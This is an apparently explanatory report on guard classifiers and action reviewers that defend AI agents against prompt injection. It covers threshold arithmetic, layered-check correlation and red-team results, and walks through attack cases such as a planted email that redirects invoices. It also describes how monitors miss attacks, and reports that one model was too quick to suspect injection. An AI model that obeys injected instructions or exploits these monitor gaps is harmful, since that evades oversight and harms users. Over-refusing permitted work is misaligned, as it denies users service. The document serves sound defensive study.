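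**Auto-review** depends on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow the action. In Trębacz and colleagues' example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied 7, and Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those, so a person had to step in 3 times instead of 720.

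Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also look things up for itself, through checks that don't change anything, although it rarely does. This should make it better at telling where a file name or an address came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever an attacker has planted. Neither company's checker sees the agent's hidden reasoning.

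The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode denied 83% of real ones, but synthetic cases may be easier, so these figures don't show which is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injections that ran hostile code, stole secrets or uploaded data, and 90.2% when the set also included deletions and tampering. They say most of the additional misses were not serious, but that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer.

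Auto-review's biggest limitation is that it only checks requests to leave the sandbox, so no one reviews a harmful action that the sandbox already allows. OpenAI therefore advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox with narrow rules, and warns that a broad rule for something like Python can remove the boundary altogether.

### Forwarding the mailbox

If the email agent obeys the vendor inquiry and proposes to forward the mailbox, a classifier like the one in auto mode would receive the user's request and the proposed call but not the vendor's email. That would be enough to deny the call, because sending private data to an address the user never mentioned breaks one of the classifier's default rules. The agent could then go back to drafting replies. Chrome's critic should detect the mismatch between the request and the call from the metadata, and the browser would also try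 to ask the user before sending. AlignmentCheck could detect the first sign of the attack in the agent's reasoning. Auto-review checks calls to an outside app only if the app or the user's configuration marks them as needing approval.

A less obvious attack would affect these designs differently. Suppose the user asks the agent to send this month's invoices to the accountant but doesn't give an address. The agent has to find one in the mailbox, where an attacker has sent an email claiming that the accountant's address has changed. The user did ask for the invoices to be sent, so only the recipient is wrong. A checker without tool results can't determine whether the address came from an old, genuine message or from the attacker. A checker with tool results can trace it to the new email, but then has to determine whether that email's claim is true, which the agent just got wrong. The safest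 response is to ask the user to confirm the address.

Some injections don't produce a suspicious tool call. When the competition injection hid a contract deadline from the user, the agent's only action was to mark a message as read, which most action classifiers would rightly allow. An output classifier could detect the omission only by comparing the agent's summary with the inbox, which would require it to read the attacker's email too.

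## Thresholds, false alarms and the arithmetic of combined checks

An agent with one classifier on its inputs and another on its actions may go through hundreds of checks in a session, so even an error rate that looks tiny for one check adds up. The two classifiers together may also stop far fewer attacks than their separate miss rates suggest.

### One classifier, many thresholds

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen input classifiers on tool results from AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard, the small encoder designed to reduce over-defense, flagged nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo results that contained an injection, but also 20% of the harmless ones. At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of the harmless results, it detected 2.1% of the injections.

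A classifier ranks texts by score, and the threshold sets only the score at which the harness flags them, so moving it doesn't make the classifier better at telling attacks from harmless text. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, so a threshold high enough to let it through would let nearly every attack through too. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a milder case with Meta's original Prompt Guard, which detected 22.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%, but only 12.8% at 1%.

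A good AUC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no developer would use. When Liu gave a detector called Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool result, its AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it detected at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that the models with the best rankings were not always the best at strict thresholds.

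Sometimes no threshold is good enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for an F1 score of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security and related topics. No detector achieved both. The best, a DeBERTa encoder, still flagged at least 22.6% of those prompts on average. In one training run, 32.1% of the harmless prompts in a larger set scored above 0.9 and 62.8% scored below 0.1, so moving the threshold between those two values would have changed the result for few of them.

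Thresholds don't carry over between classifiers. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### When nearly everything is harmless

Suppose an agent product handles one million tool results, of which 100 are malicious. Its input classifier detects 90% of the attacks and flags 0.4% of the harmless results. It therefore flags 90 attacks and about 4,000 harmless results, so only about 2.2% of its alarms are real.

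That 2.2% is the classifier's precision. It depends on the base rate *r*, the share of all tool results that are malicious:

precision = *r*·*d* / (*r*·*d* + (1 − *r*)·*f*)

Here *d* is the share of attacks the classifier detects and *f* is its false positive rate. In the example, detecting every attack would raise precision only to 2.4%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.04% would raise it to 18%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a classifier here, because one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the results correctly, compared with 99.6% for the one in the example.

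Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their DeBERTa detector, which had an F1 score above 0.98. If one input in ten were an injection, 89.3% of the detector's alarms would be real, but if one in a thousand were, only 7.0% would be.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies. An assistant that reads a public inbox will receive more injections than a coding agent in a private repository. Test sets don't reveal the true rate, because testers choose the proportion of injections.

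A classifier with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example raises about 44 false alarms for every attack it detects. That is acceptable if each false alarm only adds a line of warning text, but probably not if each one aborts a user's task.

### False alarms over a whole session

If an agent goes through 200 checks in a session and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. Auto mode's false positive rate on real traffic was 0.4%, so that rate is realistic for a good classifier.

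Liu measured the effect on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, counting a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool results. The tasks were short, averaging 3.5 tool results each. The last column of the table comes from a separate set that included attacks.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged at the default threshold | Tasks blocked | Attacks detected at 1% false positives |
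|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

Horizon-Labs is a 2026 detector trained on text like the tool results that agents read. Prompt Guard 2 does much better here than in Lan and colleagues' test, probably because AgentDojo's attacks are mostly explicit overrides, which it is meant to detect. The last column also somewhat overstates every detector's performance, because Liu chose each threshold using the test data, whereas a developer would have to choose it in advance.

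With 3.5 results per task, PIGuard would have blocked about 70% of the tasks if its false alarms were independent. The measured figure is lower partly because tasks vary in length, and probably also because false alarms cluster in certain kinds of text. Clustering may also make the 55% figure for a long session too high, since some users would get several false alarms in a session because of the files they work with, and others would get none.

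If every false alarm ended the session, up to 55% of these 200-check sessions would fail unnecessarily. If the agent can retry, as Anthropic allows in auto mode, the average session has 0.8 false alarms, each of which usually wastes one step. A warning is even less disruptive.

Retries work less well when the classifier keeps blocking commands for the same reason. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely rare, but an agent whose harmless command was blocked will often try a similar one next. Auto mode's limit of three consecutive denials could therefore stop harmless sessions more often than if false alarms were independent.

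### From a planted text to a harmful action

With both kinds of classifier in place, an injection causes a harmful action only if four things happen. The agent reads the injection, the input classifier misses it, the model obeys it and the action classifier allows the resulting action. The chance of all four is

P(success) = P(read) × P(missed | read) × P(obeyed | read, missed) × P(allowed | read, missed, obeyed)

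where the vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, but each factor applies only to the attacks that have made it through the earlier steps.

Take attacks that the agent is certain to read. If the input classifier misses 30% of them, the model obeys 10% and the action classifier misses 10%, multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.3%. This assumes that attacks that pass the input classifier are no harder to stop than the rest, but they may well be the subtlest. If the action classifier misses half of them, the success rate is 1.5%, five times as high.

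A gap that large would mean the action classifier's 10% miss rate came from a test with easier attacks. On the same 100 attacks, a classifier that misses only 10 can't miss half of the 30 that got past the input classifier, because that would be 15. Vendors often test their classifiers on different attacks, so a developer who multiplies published miss rates could make this mistake.

The share of attacks that the model obeys can shift too. Gupta and Tembey found that some internal detectors were better at catching failed attacks than successful ones. If a developer used one of these to screen inputs, the model would probably obey more than 10% of the attacks the detector missed.

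Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two checks that judge the same input. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When *ρ* is zero, only the simple product remains. Any positive correlation makes the two checks together weaker than the product suggests.

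### Do two layers fail independently?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that auto mode's layers "fail independently" because the probes act on incoming data and the action classifier acts on outgoing actions. This design removes one shared weakness, at least in Claude Code, because the action classifier never receives the wording that gets an injection past the probe.

Checks that read different things can still miss the same attacks. When an injected instruction is a plausible step in the user's task, the probe has little to detect and the resulting action looks authorized. The email with a false new address for the accountant is one example. Testing whether the layers fail independently would require knowing which attacks each one misses from the same set, but the system card gives results only for the model alone, with the probes, or with both layers.

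*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the closest published test. Yang tested 174 pattern rules and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a classifier should block. The rules and judges all evaluated the proposed action, so the test covered several action classifiers rather than an input check followed by an action check.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
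|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The two judges let through almost five times as many harmful actions as independent judges would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Two judges equalled 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair, and the rules plus one judge equalled 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

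Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's misses fell by 20%, but the new rules stopped none of the harmful actions that any three of the judges had all let through.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but fragile. Developers had tuned the rules on some of the same actions, and the rules missed 52.9% on a set not used for tuning. On risky shell commands collected by another team, the combinations of rules and a judge fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges in the main data but could not establish independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks.

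Auto mode's layers probably overlap less than Yang's judges, which all read the same text. Both layers still depend on language models, so they may have more in common than a judge and a list of patterns. Anthropic's article on auto mode claims only that getting past both layers is significantly harder than getting past either one. That is easier to defend than a claim that requires the layers' errors to be independent.

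A developer can avoid guessing at correlations by attacking the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with jailbreaks against Vicuna-7B, an old open model. When they tested six safeguards separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them, compared with 57% when they attacked the six together.

Combining safeguards also increased false alarms. Seven safeguards tested separately refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, but together they refused 83. Some safeguards changed the prompt or how the model generated its reply, which led to refusals that none of them caused alone. Most of these safeguards were weak, so the gap may be a different size in current products.

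### Attackers who try again

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but the measured success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

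As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the likely explanation is that successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. Suppose an attack could succeed in only one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, and each attempt there had a 5.6% chance. The average over all scenarios would still be 0.2%. In 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in that scenario and no chance in the others, which averages to 2.1% across all scenarios. Further successes in a scenario the attacker has already broken raise the success rate per attempt but not the chance of at least one success.

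Anthropic found an extreme case of this when it tested Opus 5 on operating a computer screen. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded across 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts each. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would probably have broken about nine scenarios. The attacker broke only one, where about 7.5% of attempts must have succeeded.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. A classifier that misses 30% of attacks would miss five independent attempts in a row only 0.24% of the time. But this helps only if somebody acts on the earlier alarms, which is hard when nearly all alarms are false. An attacker can also spread the attempts over thousands of users, or find one wording that the classifier misses and keep using it.

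### Cascades

In a cascade, such as auto mode's two-stage action classifier, a check that uses little compute decides which items a more compute-intensive one examines. The harness blocks an item only if both checks flag it, while with separate layers either check can trigger a block. Suppose two independent classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless items. As separate layers, they would miss 1% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless items. As a cascade, they would miss 19% of attacks but flag only 0.01% of harmless items. Lowering the first check's threshold would reduce those misses.

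When a lighter first check passes some items on to a second, the average compute per item is *c*₁ + *s*·*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute each check uses per item and *s* is the share of items passed on. In the jailbreak cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built from two classifiers, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *s* was about 10%, so the cascade used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute because it checked all the traffic.

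This explains why replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe cut total compute by a further factor of eight. Only part of the savings came from the cascade design. The two-classifier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer version of the second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own.

Average waiting time follows the same formula. At the speeds Lan and colleagues measured, if Prompt Guard 2 passed 10% of texts on to GPT-5.5, the average wait would be 0.44 seconds, though one text in ten would still take almost four seconds. They had to pass on 91.8%, which would raise the average to 3.6 seconds.

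*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe sends uncertain cases, rather than flagged ones, to a language model. If the probe's threshold is *t*, the language model decides cases that score between *t* − *δ* and *t* + *δ*, and the probe decides the rest. A wider band costs more, and widening it beyond a certain point also increased the error rate in Google's tests, though the error bars were wide. At that point the language model must have been overturning more of the probe's correct decisions than its wrong ones.

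Such a band can't catch attacks that the first check confidently scores as harmless, because those attacks never reach the language model. In Lan and colleagues' test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 confidently scored most of the attacks it missed as harmless.

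## How far classifiers reduce attack success

The most direct way to measure how much protection a guard classifier adds is to run the same attacks against the same agent with and without it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports such comparisons for coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer use comparisons tested only the probes that scan tool results and warn the model, while the browsing comparison also included the action classifier.

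### Probes on their own

For the coding test, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 per model. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, or 2,800 per model. All the models in the table used extended thinking.

| Test and model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
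|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
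| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding scenarios, the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They made almost no difference for Mythos 5, where successful attempts fell from about 36 to about 33 and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose. Anthropic attributes the rise to chance, because it came from scenarios that went from no successes to one success in 200 attempts.

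The probes did less in computer use. They reduced the number of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 28%, but Shade broke one more scenario than before. Anthropic doesn't explain the weaker result. One possible reason is that the attacks reach the model as text in a screenshot, which may be harder for a probe to recognize.

In most rows, the probes lowered the scenario count much less than the success rate per attempt, so they offer less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test from February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

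The July card also has rows for models running without extended thinking, but some of them are wrong. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had left thinking on by mistake for the Claude 5 models. With thinking off, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 3.57% of the time, compared with 0.39% in the July card, and probes lowered this only to 3.29%.

### Stronger attackers and human ones

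The stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan used in September succeeded far more often on the same 40 coding scenarios, both with and without probes.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
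| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes cut the number of successful attacks by four fifths, but every scenario that attackers could break without the probes was still broken at least once with them. The probes therefore seriously hinder an attacker who has one try but only slightly delay one who has 200.

With extended thinking on, the probes removed only a fifth of the successful attacks against Sonnet 5. With it off, attacks succeeded twice as often and the probes helped even less, lowering the success rate from 40.30% to 37.51%. A weaker probe for Sonnet 5 would explain both results better than the possibility that attacks that beat a resistant model are subtle ones that a probe also tends to miss.

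The September tests also show that a different guard classifier made prompt injection easier. The July tests had left out the cybersecurity classifier, which passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. When Gray Swan repeated the original coding test with this classifier on, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. In the Opus 5 test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response. In the Fable 5.1 test, Opus 4.8 answered 95%, and attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time, though none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With probes on as well, the rates fell to 0.39% for Opus 5 and 2.05% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

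Human attackers succeeded much less often. For the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bug bounty in which experts attacked models whose identities were hidden, across 11 new scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. The Claude models ran without probes or other product safeguards, while other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may include safeguards. The attack success rate was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

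In the bounty's coding scenarios, people's attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 7.03% for the original Shade. Part of this gap arose because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, whereas Shade could reuse an attack that worked. Because the starting rates differ so much, a developer can't assume that the 70% reduction from one test holds for another kind of attacker.

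### Both layers in the browser

When Anthropic first piloted its browser extension in August 2025, its safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The 2026 results are far better, even though the tests used stronger attacks.

Anthropic ran the current test itself, using attacks from professional red-teamers in 129 browser environments, with 10 attempts at each. The July card reports results without safeguards and with auto mode, which combines the probes and the action classifier. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers the same environments and also reports results with an earlier set of safeguards. The newer set is labelled "updated safeguards" there, but its figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 match the July card's figures for auto mode exactly. The table shows the success rate per attempt, with the number of broken environments in brackets. All the models used extended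 thinking.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards or auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% (98) | 24.7% (60) | 1.16% (7) |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.5% (5) | 0.08% (1) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 6.5% (25) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% (19) | 2.0% (8) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | – | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | – | 0% (0) |

These are the largest reductions in any of the tests, and unlike the probe results, they hold whether success is counted by environment or by attempt. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut successful attacks from about 406 to 1, out of 1,290 attempts. The Sonnet 4.6 row is also good evidence that the safeguards improved between versions, since the model stayed the same.

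The June figures may overstate how well the updated safeguards work, though. Anthropic developed the safeguards in response to Mythos 5's 6.5% result on this test, then reported their results on the same 129 environments. Anthropic never trains on these environments, but safeguards revised until they do well on one test will usually do somewhat worse on a new one.

Anthropic's September test used 110 environments and attacks that the testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5. With auto mode, only one attack in the whole test succeeded. It was against Fable 5, after the cybersecurity classifier had passed the session to Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, older models were answering after such a fallback in 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, although only 16%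 of the attempts involved a fallback.

None of the September attackers revised an attack after auto mode blocked it. The results therefore show how well auto mode handles attacks aimed at an older, unprotected model.

### Which layer does the work?

In Anthropic's August 2026 browser results, the November 2025 probes lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With current probes and the action classifier together, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. If probes alone do almost nothing and both layers together stop almost every attack, the action classifier appears to account for nearly all of the reduction.

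If the probes removed only 5% of the successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8, as they did for Opus 4.5, the success rate would fall from 31.5% to about 30%, and the action classifier would have to stop 99.7% of the remaining attacks to reach 0.08%. If the probes removed 70%, as in the coding test, the rate would fall to about 9.4%, and the action classifier would still have to stop 99.1% of the remaining attacks.

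Those block rates are suspiciously high, however, because the action classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks in Anthropic's March test and 11% of the dangerous commands in its study of human approval. Either the browser attacks involved unusually blatant actions, or the current probes are much better than the ones that guarded Opus 4.5.

The June table is consistent with more effective probes. The earlier safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, and an action classifier would need to stop only 84% of the remaining attacks to bring it down to 0.08%. If the earlier safeguards consisted only of probes, then the probes accounted for most of the reduction for that model. But the same safeguards left Mythos 5 at 6.5% and Sonnet 4.6 at 24.7%, so the probes' share would depend heavily on the model. The card's browser section doesn't specify what either set of safeguards contained.

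A clean ablation, which is an experiment that removes one part at a time, would run the same attacks against the same model four times:

1. with neither layer
2. with the probes only
3. with the action classifier only
4. with both layers

The published results come from different experiments. The comparison with probes alone used an older model and older probes, and no test ran the action classifier without the probes. The action classifier probably contributes most in the browser, because it can block a harmful action while a probe only warns the model, but the data don't show how much it contributes.

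### What zero successes can show

Anthropic also paid for an outside test. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 indirect injection scenarios 10 times against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test environment, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode.

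The Codex result is better evidence of a classifier's value because there were many successful attacks to remove. They fell from 137 to 42, a 69% reduction. Some of the reduction may be due to the sandbox that Auto-review relies on, since Full Access presumably lifts the sandbox's restrictions as well. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent on the Claude models, because without it an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160 runs across the three models. If auto mode had no effect, a second round of testing would still produce zero successes about one time in seven. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but it reveals very little about how much their classifiers help.

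A result of zero also doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a test would give a result of zero less than 5% of the time.

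The bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%, if all 720 runs are counted as independent. But the ten runs of each scenario share a task and much the same attack, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound lies between the two. For the July browser test, the same calculation gives 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts were independent and 2.3% if only the 129 environments were.

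A 4% attack success rate might be tolerable for a user whose one agent encounters a few hostile pages a year. For a product that receives thousands of injections a day, the difference between 4% and 0.4% matters a great deal. Narrowing that range requires testing more scenarios rather than running the same ones more times.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. This could make the test harder for later Claude models, since attacks often carry over within a model family, or easier, since Anthropic trains new models on attacks that beat the old ones. The testers used their own browser integration for both products, so the results leave out any protection built into the companies' own extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one, so too little reasoning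 is unlikely to explain Sol's worse result.

### The user's task can fail along with the attack

Academic tests usually measure whether the agent completes the user's task as well as whether the attack succeeds. AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, was released in 2024 and checks the two separately. AgentDyn works similarly but uses longer, more open-ended tasks in shopping, coding and daily life.

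Dhouib and colleagues ran both benchmarks with and without Prompt Guard 2 as a filter on tool results, using only static attacks. Their agents used two open models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

| Agent and benchmark | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, Prompt Guard 2 | User's tasks completed under attack, no filter | User's tasks completed under attack, Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
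| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 16.1% | 64.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 34.1% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 5.7% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 15.7% |

For Gemma on AgentDojo, the filter lowered attack success by 23 points but also lowered the completion of user tasks by 21. The trade-off was worse on AgentDyn, where the filter lowered attack success by 15 or 16 points and task completion by 21.

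The loss probably occurred because the filter withheld poisoned tool results that also contained information the agent needed. False alarms don't explain it, since on clean tasks the filter left Gemma's score at 84.5% on AgentDojo and lowered it only from 61.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn. Gemma's scores on five other tool-use benchmarks without attacks didn't change. Training the model with RAISED avoided this problem, and Gemma then completed 80.5% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, more than with no defense.

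On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, the protection from Prompt Guard 2 depended heavily on how the attack was worded. The benchmark has a plain version and an "enhanced" version, which adds an explicit demand to disregard earlier instructions. With the classifier in place, attack success against Nemotron fell from 33.7% to 0.2% on the enhanced version but only from 26.7% to 24.7% on the plain one. This gap is to be expected, because Prompt Guard 2's developers define attacks as explicit overrides. Testing on the enhanced version alone would make the classifier look almost completely effective.

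The prompt injection tables in Anthropic's system cards report attack success but not task completion, so they can't show whether auto mode also reduces task completion. Any reduction is probably smaller, because auto mode's probes leave the text in place and its action classifier lets the agent try another way. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its auto mode sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the denials were correct.

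Models that resist injections without a classifier can be overcautious too. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the browser tests without safeguards, and some Anthropic employees who tried it before release complained that it was too quick to suspect prompt injection.

### Auto mode and human approval

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user by default, so human approval is the other natural baseline. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and the dangerous commands appeared only as text in the prompt, so nothing harmful could run.

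Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers were no better at spotting the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116) than the rest (137 of 937), and were possibly worse.

Human review may still be useful, since the testers had little at stake. Someone who sees one prompt a week, about their own database, may well read it. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do exercise judgment when the question seems worth their time.

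The study also tested dangerous commands in general rather than prompt injection. A hijacked agent might produce the same permission request as a careless one, and then the results would apply to prompt injection too. But if an attacker chose an action that looked like part of the task, the request would be harder for people to judge, and probably for the classifier too.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the study but less controlled, because people choose their own mode and those who choose auto mode may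 do different work. The percentages would also shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

### Apollo Research's attacks on the action classifier

Apollo Research tested the action classifier more aggressively in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the classifier missed. The attacks came from three datasets, covering broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, this time including attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

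Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those missed before and missed about 2% of those caught before. The 2% is a larger loss than it looks, because far more attacks had been caught than missed. If 120 of 1,000 attacks had originally been missed, the stronger classifier would catch about 60 of them but miss about 18 others, leaving 78 misses, or 7.8%. This is close to the combined 7%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over to unseen attacks.

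Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. This makes the figure more useful than the zeros in the browser tests for anyone worried about a determined attacker. But Apollo tested whether the classifier would block a harmful action, not whether an injection could get Claude to attempt one. The 7% is therefore the miss rate of one layer, which an attacker would reach only after getting past the probes and the model.

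## How guard classifiers fail

Apollo Research deliberately searched for gaps in auto mode's action classifier and found some. Guard classifiers also miss attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A classifier may fail because the text is unlike anything in its training data, because it lacks a fact about the user that it needs to classify the case correctly, or because the harness never shows it the harmful action. More training data helps with only some of these problems.

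### Text from an unfamiliar source

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labeled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test examples are new to the classifier, but they come from the same collections as the training examples and share their formatting and habits of wording. Real attackers' text and real users' emails come from other sources.

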